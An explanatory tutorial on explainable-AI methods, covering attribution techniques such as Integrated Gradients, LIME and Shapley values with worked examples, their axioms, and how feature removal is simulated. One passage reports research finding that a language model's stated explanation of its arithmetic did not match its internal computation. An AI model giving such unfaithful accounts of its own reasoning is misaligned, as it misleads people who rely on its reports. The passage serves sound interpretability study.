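# Explanation methods for image, text, tabular, time-series and reinforcement-learning models

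## What does it mean to explain a model, and what kinds of explanation exist?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of methods that show people why a machine-learning model gave a certain output, or how the model behaves in general. These methods are needed for models known as black boxes, such as large neural networks. Their inputs and outputs are visible, but the computation in between is a long chain of arithmetic on numbers that nobody chose by hand, and a person learns almost nothing from reading those numbers.

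Mersha, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, mention some of the people who want a model explained, such as a loan applicant rejected by a bank's system, a student given a bad grade by an automated marker, and developers looking for errors in their own models. They also quote several conflicting definitions of "interpretability" and "explainability". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the two words interchangeably, which loses little.

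### Models and their inputs

For the purpose of explanation, a model is a function that takes an input x and returns a score f(x), such as a house price or the probability that a patient will die. A classifier returns one score for each class, usually probabilities that add up to one, and an explanation concerns one of these scores. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers, explains the class with the highest score by default, but a person can also ask why another class scored so low.

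The form of the input x depends on the type of data, and so does the feature, the unit that receives a score in an explanation. An image is a grid of pixels with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Even a small image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. None of them means anything to a person on its own, so the feature is often a whole region. A text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Unlike a pixel, which can get slightly brighter, a token such as "not" can't change by a small amount.

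In tabular data, each input is a row of named columns, which serve as ready-made features. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, each a row of 46 columns such as age, asthma (yes or no) and heart rate. The column names can be misleading, though. The database stored a heart rate of 0 for 91% of these patients, either because nobody had measured it or because somebody had assumed it was normal.

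A time series is an ordered sequence of measurements, often of several variables at once, so an explanation can assign importance to a moment, a variable, or one variable at one moment. *T-MoXAI* (2026), a framework for explaining time-series models, cites RETAIN, an earlier medical model that gives one set of weights to a patient's past visits and another to the clinical variables within each visit.

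### Agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts again and again in some environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state s. It picks an action a, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. For a warehouse robot the state might hold its position and battery charge, the actions might be to move, lift or recharge, and each delivery might earn a reward of 1. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines a state as a set of features, so that word carries over from the other settings. (Some agents see only part of the state. What they see is an observation.)

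The policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may assign one action to each state, π(s) = a, or give a probability for every action, π(a|s). Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected total reward, or return. Many agents also estimate a value Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

A policy is a function from an input to an action or to scores for actions, so methods made for classifiers will often run on it, but they leave out time. A robot may turn left now because it will need a charging point in ten minutes, and a heatmap over the current camera image does not show that. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions with the environment, or the whole policy.

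### Scope, timing and access

A local explanation concerns one output: why did this patient get a high risk score? A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole: what does age do to risk scores in general? Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the gap precise. Feature j has no global effect if some function g of the other features alone gives the same output everywhere:

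f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every x,

where x₋ⱼ is the input without feature j. The feature has no local effect at x if the equation holds merely in a neighbourhood of x. A model might ignore blood pressure for every patient under 50 and lean on it heavily for the rest. A local explanation for a patient of 30 would then leave blood pressure out, correctly, and a global one would have to put it in.

One way to get a global explanation is to average local ones, as Stefani and colleagues do in their definitions. But if a column raises the score for half the patients and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, its average contribution is zero and it appears to have no effect. Averaging absolute values avoids this problem. For text, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers mostly prefer local explanations because single predictions are easier to inspect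 and check.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model. A built-in explanation, also called "intrinsic" or "ante-hoc", lies in the model's own structure, as in a short decision tree or a formula with a handful of weights. Stefani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models simple enough to read cannot compete on images. That seems right for images, but it does not necessarily hold for tables. On the pneumonia records, the readable model of Caruana and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which is much harder to read. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

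Calling an explanation "built-in" also doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. Many networks contain attention weights, numbers that set how much each part of the input counts in the next step of the computation. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several groups found evidence that cast doubt on this view. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" must be verified like any other.

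Then there is the practical matter of what a method needs from the model. Four kinds of access come up again and again:

- Outputs only. The user sends in inputs and sees what comes back. A method that needs nothing more is model-agnostic.
- Gradients. The user can also compute how fast the score changes as each input number changes.
- Internal activations. The user can read, and sometimes overwrite, the numbers that a network's inner layers produce on the way to the output.
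- Control of training. The user picks the form of the model or its data, or trains it again. Built-in explanations need this almost by definition, because somebody has to settle the structure before training starts.

*OpenXAI* (2022), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, includes four that need gradients and two that need only outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access allows only queries, grey-box access adds some internals such as probabilities, and white-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. The paper classes documentation, code and training data separately as "outside-the-box" access. Explanation methods that point to training examples need the training data, even with full access to the network.

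The vendor of a commercial language model usually determines which explanation methods outsiders can use. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) notes that outsiders typically get only black-box access, possibly without output probabilities, and that vendors do not share their training data. For reinforcement-learning agents, a model-agnostic method works from behaviour an observer can record.

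Scope, timing and access can vary independently in principle, but some combinations are more common in practice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for software that analyses tissue slides, finds that most of them are local, post-hoc and dependent on the internals of a particular kind of model. Some methods also fit several categories at once. *GFGE* (2026) gives the example of a counterfactual search guided by attributions.

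### The forms an explanation can take

| Form | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (attribution) | A number for each feature that says how much it contributed to one output; over an image, a heatmap or saliency map | "Being 85 added about 0.35 to this patient's risk score." |
| Rules | Conditions with a conclusion | "If the patient has asthma, predict lower risk." |
| Concepts | Properties that people can name, matched to something inside the model | "The zebra score depends strongly on 'striped'." |
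| Examples | Cases from the data that resemble the input or contrast with it | "These three training photographs are the closest to this one." |
| Counterfactuals | A small change to the input that would have changed the output | "With two fewer open bank accounts, the applicant would have got the loan." |
| Readable models | A model that people can follow, either the working model itself or a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one | 56 graphs, each showing what one column or pair of columns adds to the risk |
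| Policy summaries | A selection of an agent's behaviour that stands for the whole | Ten short clips of a robot at moments when its choice mattered most |

Researchers use some of these forms more than others. *A survey on multimodal explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Metta, Monreale and Rinzivillo, 2026) covers 155 publications on models that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text. This is a large part of the field, but not all of it. In 88.4% of the publications, the explanations were visual or quantitative, while concept-based explanations were rare.

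### Faithful and plausible explanations

Any of these forms can be written in ordinary prose, and a language model will write an explanation of its own answer on request. The difference between faithfulness and plausibility is most visible in such prose. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how right it looks to people.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It found two parallel paths inside the network, one that estimated the sum and another that computed its exact last digit. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible and arithmetically correct, but it doesn't match the computation found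 in the network. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain sums from text people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The company says its tracing tools capture only a fraction of the computation, so the model may use more than these two paths. The written explanation could still be accurate, but only if the carrying happens in the part the tools missed.

Plausibility and faithfulness are easier to confuse when the model classifies images. Stefani and colleagues compare heatmaps from image classifiers with recordings of where people looked, and treat the human gaze as ground truth. A close match makes a heatmap plausible but not necessarily faithful. A classifier may rely on something in the background that no person would look at, and a faithful heatmap would then match the gaze recordings badly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part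 in assessing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

An explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) observes that a wrong answer can come with an accurate account of how the model went wrong. Such an account is very useful to a developer. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation gives the model's real reasoning.

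They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and so loses something. To measure the degree, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is sensible, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that different tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

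### The model and the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model, while the person reading it may want to know about a disease or a market.

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One rule-learning program produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the care was so good that they died less often than other patients. The rule was true of the data, but a hospital that used it to send asthmatics home could have killed some of them. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the team decided against using them on patients because, although it could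 have fixed the asthma problem, it had no way of knowing what similar problems the networks contained.

"Asthma matters" can therefore mean several things, which Raskutti and colleagues separate. It can mean that changing the asthma entry changes the model's score, which is true, and the score goes down. It can mean that asthma and survival go together in the records, which is also true. It can mean that the best possible model would predict worse without the asthma column, which depends on whether other columns carry the same information. Or it can mean that asthma itself changes a patient's chance of dying. That effect runs in the opposite direction, as Caruana and colleagues write that asthmatics are at much higher risk without hospital care.

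Some papers go further and deny that feature importance describes the world at all. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) calls it an artefact of the algorithm, because a different algorithm would rank the features differently. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) is more cautious and treats the explanations from its own method as primarily statements about a single fitted model. The asthma case supports the more cautious view. The rule learner, a logistic regression and the much later model of Caruana and colleagues all found the same pattern, so it reflected how hospitals treated people rather than a quirk of one algorithm.

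The kind of explanation people need depends on what they want to learn. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) contrasts two cases. An applicant whom a bank has refused needs an explanation that is true to the model, because only a change in something the bank's model uses can change its decision. A biologist who trains a model on gene activity to learn which genes govern the response to a cancer drug needs an explanation that is true to the data, because many other models would fit the data equally well. If two genes rise and fall together and the model happens to use only one, the biologist wants the explanation to include both.

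## How can a prediction be divided among its inputs?

An attribution gives each feature a share of one output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that this leaves as many unknowns as features and only one prediction to determine them, so infinitely many answers fit. A row of the pneumonia records, for example, has 46 unknown shares and one risk score. Economists faced the same problem when splitting the cost of a joint project among several parties, and two of the methods below come from their work.

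A small function shows where the difficulty lies:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁x₂

The function 2x₁ + x₁x₂ equals 5 at the input (1, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), the reference input that represents both features being absent. There are therefore 5 points to divide. Two of them come from 2x₁ and belong to x₁. The other three come from x₁x₂, which is zero unless both features are present, and the methods disagree only about how to divide these three.

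### Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself, one rate of change per feature:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i. In the example, ∂f/∂x₁ = 2 + x₂ = 5 and ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁ = 1, so the gradient is (5, 1). This method needs a differentiable model and access to its gradients. For a neural network, one backward pass computes them. Captum, an open-source library for PyTorch models, implements the gradient and the other methods in this section.

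These numbers are rates, not shares of the 5 points. They also depend on units: a weight in grams gets a gradient a thousand times smaller than the same weight in kilograms. Multiplying each rate by the feature's value turns it into an amount:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input gives (1 × 5, 3 × 1) = (5, 3). These attributions add up to 8, although the function's output is 5, because both features get full credit for the three points they share.

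Gradient times input also has a baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, observe that it implicitly measures every feature from zero. For temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, zero is arbitrary. Converting a temperature column from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes a reading of 20 °C to 68 °F and multiplies its score by almost 1.9, even if the model makes the same predictions.

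A worse problem is saturation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. Both gradient methods would therefore give x very little importance.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, works as follows:

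1. Choose a baseline x′.
2. Draw a straight line from x′ to the input x.
3. Compute the gradient at many points along the line.
4. Average the gradients for each feature and multiply by the distance that feature travelled.

As a formula:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the line is (α, 3α), with α running from 0 to 1. The gradient along it is (2 + 3α, α), which averages (3.5, 0.5). Multiplying by the distances 1 and 3 gives (3.5, 1.5), so each feature gets half of the three shared points and the total is 5. On the saturating curve, the method returns the full 0.993.

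The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus, provided the function is smooth enough along the line. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, so the user can check the approximation by adding up the scores. If the total is too far from f(x) − f(x′), the sum needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

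Each step requires one gradient computation, so the model must be differentiable. A decision tree is not, because its output is constant except where it jumps, and the gradients along the line are therefore all zero.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards through a neural network. It treats the score f(x) as an amount of "relevance" and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's portion again, until it reaches the inputs. The basic rule is

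Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to it, the activation of i times the weight between them. Each layer passes on the total it received. Variants of the rule add a small constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by nearly zero, or favour positive contributions, and transformers need further rules of their own.

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, instead passes differences back through the network. It runs the network on both the input and a reference input and records how much each unit's activation changes. For a unit with one input, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input and uses this ratio, called the multiplier, in place of the gradient. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do in the chain rule. Because the multiplier is computed over the whole difference from the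 reference, it can be nonzero even where the gradient is zero.

LRP and DeepLIFT take only about one backward pass, but they need the weights and activations of a differentiable network and a rule for each kind of layer. The rules above cover weighted sums and one-input activations but not the product x₁x₂, so neither method gives a standard attribution for the running example.

They also have a more basic weakness, which Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate with two tiny networks. Both use the ReLU, a common activation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

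A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks A and B return the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B. In A, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises only from 0 to 1, so the Rescale rule halves the contributions from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In B, the inner ReLU turns a rise of 3 into a rise of 2, and the outer ReLU leaves the contributions unchanged. LRP also gives different answers for the two networks, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

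Two trained networks could make the same prediction for each applicant and still produce different DeepLIFT explanations. This should concern a bank that uses DeepLIFT to explain its decisions, though it would not matter to someone studying the internal structure of one particular network.

### Occlusion

The remaining methods are model-agnostic, so they work on a decision tree as well as on a neural network. Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and measures the drop:

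φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by xᵢ′)

In the example, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 5 to 0, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it to 2. Occlusion therefore gives (5, 3), the same as gradient times input, with the same double counting. The method runs the model once per feature, plus once for the original input. On images, the "feature" is usually a patch that slides across the picture.

When one feature can stand in for another, occlusion errs in the opposite direction and gives too little credit. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output is x₁ + x₂ up to a maximum of 1, like an alarm that either of two sensors can set off. At (1, 1), removing either input leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives (0, 0). The gradient is also (0, 0), so neither method credits any input for the output. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both return (0.5, 0.5).

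### LIME

To catch effects like this, a method has to remove features in combination. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which fits a simple surrogate model around one input:

1. Describe the input as a row of ones, one for each part that a person can recognise, such as a word or a patch of similar pixels.
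2. Create many altered copies by switching random parts off, which turns their ones into zeros.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).
5. Fit a linear model g to the results, with at most K non-zero coefficients.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the row of ones and zeros that describes the copy z. The coefficients of g are the scores.

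With two features, there are four possible copies. The function gives 5 with both features on, 2 with x₁ alone, and 0 with x₂ alone or with neither. If the weight halves for each feature removed, the best fit is g = −4/3 + 4z₁ + 2z₂, so the scores are (4, 2). At the original input, g is 4.67 instead of 5, so the surrogate is slightly wrong even there.

More generally, if each removal multiplies the weight by q, each feature gets 3/(1 + q) of the three shared points. Equal weights (q = 1) give each feature 1.5, as with Integrated Gradients. As q approaches 0, each feature's share approaches 3, as with occlusion. The width σ therefore controls the amount of double counting, and the model does not determine the right σ.

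LIME can still be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME picked out words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would therefore be of little use outside this dataset, despite its high accuracy.

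They also describe two limits. First, a linear surrogate may fit badly if the model is strongly nonlinear near the input, although the user can measure the error on the altered copies. Second, the parts must be able to represent the reason for the prediction. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches will explain that, since the colour is everywhere. Speed depends on the model. In 2016, an explanation using 5,000 copies took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, but explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

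### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution, the players are the features. The method switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and credits each with the change it causes in the prediction. The credit depends on the order, so the method averages it over all orders.

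In the example there are two orders. If x₁ comes first, it adds 2 and x₂ then adds 3. If x₂ comes first, it adds nothing and x₁ then adds 5. The averages are (3.5, 1.5). For any number of features M, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

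The exact values are slow to compute because M features have 2ᴹ subsets. For one pneumonia patient with 46 features, they would take about 70 trillion runs of the model, or more than two years at a million runs per second.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call their version of these values SHAP and give a cheaper way to estimate them, KernelSHAP. They proved that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if the user drops the limit on coefficients, covers every subset and replaces the distance weights with

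π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of features left on and C(M, |z′|) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, a subset of one or three weighs 1/4 and a subset of two weighs 1/8. The empty and full sets get infinite weight, which forces the fit to be exact at both ends and makes the scores add up. In the running example the fit must therefore pass through 0 and 5, and it misses the two values in between, 2 and 0, by 1.5 each. That gives (3.5, 1.5) again.

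In practice, KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of the subsets, so its scores are estimates that vary between runs. It works with any model, and the open-source library shap implements it. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly by using the structure of the trees.

### Where Integrated Gradients and Shapley values part

The two methods gave the same result for the first function, but they can differ. For f = x₁x₂² at (1, 1), again with the baseline (0, 0), the output is 1. Either feature alone produces 0, so Shapley values split the output equally, (1/2, 1/2). Along the straight line (α, α) the gradient is (α², 2α²), so Integrated Gradients gives (1/3, 2/3).

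| Method | 2x₁ + x₁x₂ at (1, 3) | x₁x₂² at (1, 1) | Needs a differentiable model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (5, 1) | (1, 2) | Yes |
| Gradient times input | (5, 3), sum 8 | (1, 2), sum 3 | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | (3.5, 1.5), sum 5 | (1/3, 2/3), sum 1 | Yes |
| LRP, DeepLIFT | no standard rule for products | no standard rule for products | Yes, and its internals |
| Occlusion | (5, 3), sum 8 | (1, 1), sum 2 | No |
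| LIME, weight halved per removal | (4, 2), sum 6 | (2/3, 2/3), sum 4/3 | No |
| Shapley values | (3.5, 1.5), sum 5 | (1/2, 1/2), sum 1 | No |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that when a function is a product of powers of its inputs, each measured from its baseline value, Integrated Gradients divides the credit in proportion to the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with a baseline of zero, it would give x₁ a share of 100/101, while Shapley values would give x₁ half, an equal split that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call naive.

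Whether an equal split is sensible depends on which values x₂ can take. If x₂ records whether a word is in the sentence, it can only be 0 or 1, so x₂² equals x₂ and the exponent has no effect. An equal split is then sensible. If x₂ is a dose that could have had any value in between, the exponent affects how the model responds to it, and Integrated Gradients is easier to justify. For min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, admit that a preference for either result seems somewhat subjective.

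### The axioms

With no correct answer to compare against, researchers state properties that an attribution ought to have, called axioms, and check which methods have them. Four do most of the work:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. (A second part requires a score of zero for a feature the function does not depend on.)
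- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values and equal baselines, they get equal scores.
- Implementation invariance: two models that return the same output for every input get the same scores.

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Symmetry | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient times input | Only in special cases, such as linear models | No | Yes | Yes |
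| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LRP | Yes, but for f(x) itself | Depends on the rule | No | No |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Occlusion | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LIME | No | If it switches features off completely | If it covers all subsets without a limit on coefficients | Yes |
| Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for sensitivity refer to its first part, and those for Shapley values assume that an absent feature takes its baseline value.

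Some of these entries are disputed. Sarpong and Commey count DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as implementation-invariant, but the networks A and B are a counterexample. The same pair can be used to show that DeepLIFT violates symmetry. Swapping x₁ and x₂ never changes the output of a network that computes A(x₁, x₃) + B(x₂, x₃), yet at (3, 3, 1) DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of 2.

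Sarpong and Commey say LIME satisfies sensitivity, while Sundararajan and colleagues object that its samples may never leave a flat region around the input. Both can be right, depending on the version of LIME. A version that switches features off entirely reaches the baseline, but one that only changes numbers slightly may stay where the output is flat.

Only Integrated Gradients and Shapley values pass all four tests, but they divide x₁x₂² differently, so the four axioms do not single out one method. Each method has its own uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that add a fixed amount for each feature that is present. Among these, only Shapley values satisfy completeness, consistency and a rule that missing features score zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset, the feature's score must not fall.

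Integrated Gradients violates consistency. The functions x₁x₂ and x₁x₂² are equal whenever each feature is 0 or 1, so adding a feature to any subset changes both functions by the same amount. Consistency therefore requires each feature to have the same score in both functions, but Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) for x₁x₂ and (1/3, 2/3) for x₁x₂².

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only Integrated Gradients preserves symmetry, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the result by adding axioms, one of which requires scores to stay the same when a column changes from Fahrenheit to Celsius and the model and baseline change to match. Another of their proofs relies on proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's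 score must be proportional to its value, just as investors in one fund are paid in proportion to what they put in. They concede that proportionality is more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on which extra axiom suits the problem.

### Five hidden choices

Sarpong and Commey trace such disagreements to five choices that users often make without noticing, and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". The first function, 2x₁ + x₁x₂ at (1, 3), illustrates most of these choices.

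The reference, or baseline, is the input that the method compares against. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), x₁ does not change and the output rises from 2 to 5. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values then both give (0, 3), so the same prediction from the same model now appears to depend entirely on x₂.

Even with a fixed reference, there are many paths from it to the input. Changing x₁ first and then x₂ gives (2, 3), changing x₂ first gives (5, 0), and following the straight line gives (3.5, 1.5). Each pair adds up to 5. Shapley values average the two routes along the edges, so they match the straight-line result in this example.

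The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs a method tries and how much each counts. In LIME, q controlled this, and varying q moved the score of x₂ between 1.5 and 3. The corresponding choice in LRP and DeepLIFT is the conservation rule, which determines what quantity the network passes back and how each layer divides it.

Using the plain gradient also involves a choice, even though it has no baseline or path. The gradient describes the model only in an infinitely small neighbourhood of the input, so it does not show what the model does further away.

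The value function v(S) in Shapley's formula defines the output when only the features in S are present. The calculations above set absent features to zero. Alternatively, v(S) can be the average output over all cases in the data that match the features in S. Suppose x₂ is always three times x₁ in the data. Then x₁ = 1 implies x₂ = 3 and vice versa, so either feature alone brings the output to 5, and the two get equal scores instead of 3.5 and 1.5. This version also never runs the model on (1, 0) or (0, 3), which could not occur in such data and for which the output may mean little.

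## What does it mean to remove an input, and why does the answer depend on the data?

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all require the model's output with some features missing, but most models can't take an incomplete input. A pneumonia model with 46 columns needs 46 numbers, and an image classifier needs a colour for every pixel. These methods therefore simulate removal by replacing the missing part with something else. Different replacements can give different scores for the same prediction, even when the formula that divides credit among the features stays the same.

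### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods all work by removing features. The methods differ in three choices: how they remove a feature, what behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Seven of them look like this:

| Method | What replaces a removed feature | What the method measures | How it summarises influence |
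|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zero | One prediction | The drop when one feature goes |
| RISE | Zero | One prediction | The average output over random subsets that keep the feature |
| LIME, for images | A default such as grey | One prediction | Coefficients of a linear surrogate |
| Meaningful Perturbations | A blurred copy | One prediction | A small region whose removal lowers the score |
| KernelSHAP | Values from random rows | One prediction | Shapley values |
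| Permutation test | Values from random rows | Error over the whole dataset | The rise in error when one feature goes |
| SAGE | Values that fit the remaining features | Error over the whole dataset | Shapley values |

Meaningful Perturbations uses gradients to search for its region. The other methods need only the model's outputs, except that SAGE and the permutation test also need the correct answers. Scikit-learn implements the permutation test.

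The sign of a feature's score can depend on which model behaviour a method measures. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of death for an 85-year-old patient, mostly because of age, and the patient survives. Age gets a positive score from a method that measures the prediction, because it raised the predicted risk, but a negative score from a method that measures accuracy, because it made the prediction less accurate.

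The three choices are independent, so researchers can combine them freely, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods this way. Under their definition of removal, the model must give its original output when no features are removed, and its output must not depend on the value of any removed feature.

Two common techniques break the second condition. A blurred image still depends on the original pixels, and a large object such as a mountain remains visible. LIME's version for tables replaces a category with a different one, so the replacement depends on the original category. In a yes-or-no column such as asthma, "removing" a yes means entering a no.

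### What can stand in for a missing part

For images, the simplest replacement is black, but black pixels can themselves be evidence. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero because its value is the same as the baseline's, even if the model recognised a black cat by its fur. The average colour is not much better. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a uniform grey image unlike any photograph in it. A grey patch also adds sharp edges, which the classifier may react to.

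Inpainting avoids the edges by using a generative model to fill the gap with something plausible, based on the rest of the picture. Covert and colleagues cite work in which this kind of fill improved occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbations on numerous metrics. But if the rest of the picture shows a dog's body, the model will probably restore the missing head. The prediction then hardly changes, and the head gets a low score even if the classifier relies on it.

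Deleting a word from a text leaves no gap, but it often changes the meaning or grammar of what remains. "Not bad" without "not" has the opposite meaning, and without "bad" it is a fragment. A replacement word has its own meaning. A special mask token is neutral only for a model that has learned to treat it that way. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, note that models trained to predict the next word have no such token. For these models, padding tokens and vectors of zeros are unfamiliar inputs and do not represent missing text.

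In a table, the usual replacement for a removed value is the column's average. If the model is linear, this gives the same result as averaging the model's output over many rows, but otherwise the two can differ. Suppose very low and very high blood pressure both raise a patient's risk. A patient with average blood pressure then has a lower risk than the average across patients, so the replacement acts as a healthy value rather than a missing one. Errors in the data also distort the average. For example, 91% of the pneumonia patients have a recorded heart rate of 0. If the other 9% averaged 100 beats per minute, the column's average would be 9, a heart rate that no living patient has.

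Sampling values from the data avoids impossible averages, but the user has to decide how to sample. Drawing all the missing columns from one row keeps their relationships with each other, while drawing each column from a different row breaks them. Some methods ignore the data and draw uniformly between the lowest and highest possible values, which makes rare extremes as common as ordinary values.

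Setting a segment of a heart-rate series to zero makes it look like cardiac arrest. Replacing the segment with the series mean is less drastic, but it creates a flat stretch that may have a jump at each end, and a model that detects sudden changes may respond to the jumps. A second model can instead predict the segment from the measurements before it, but this has the same weakness as inpainting. If a patient's temperature has climbed steadily for ten hours, the predicted eleventh hour will also climb, so that hour will score close to zero however much the model being explained relies on it.

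### Regions, phrases and windows

Methods for images usually remove regions rather than single pixels. Removing one pixel rarely changes a prediction, because the pixels around it carry almost the same information. Removing pixels one at a time is also slow. An image of 224 by 224 pixels would take 50,176 runs of the model, while the same image divided into 50 regions takes 50.

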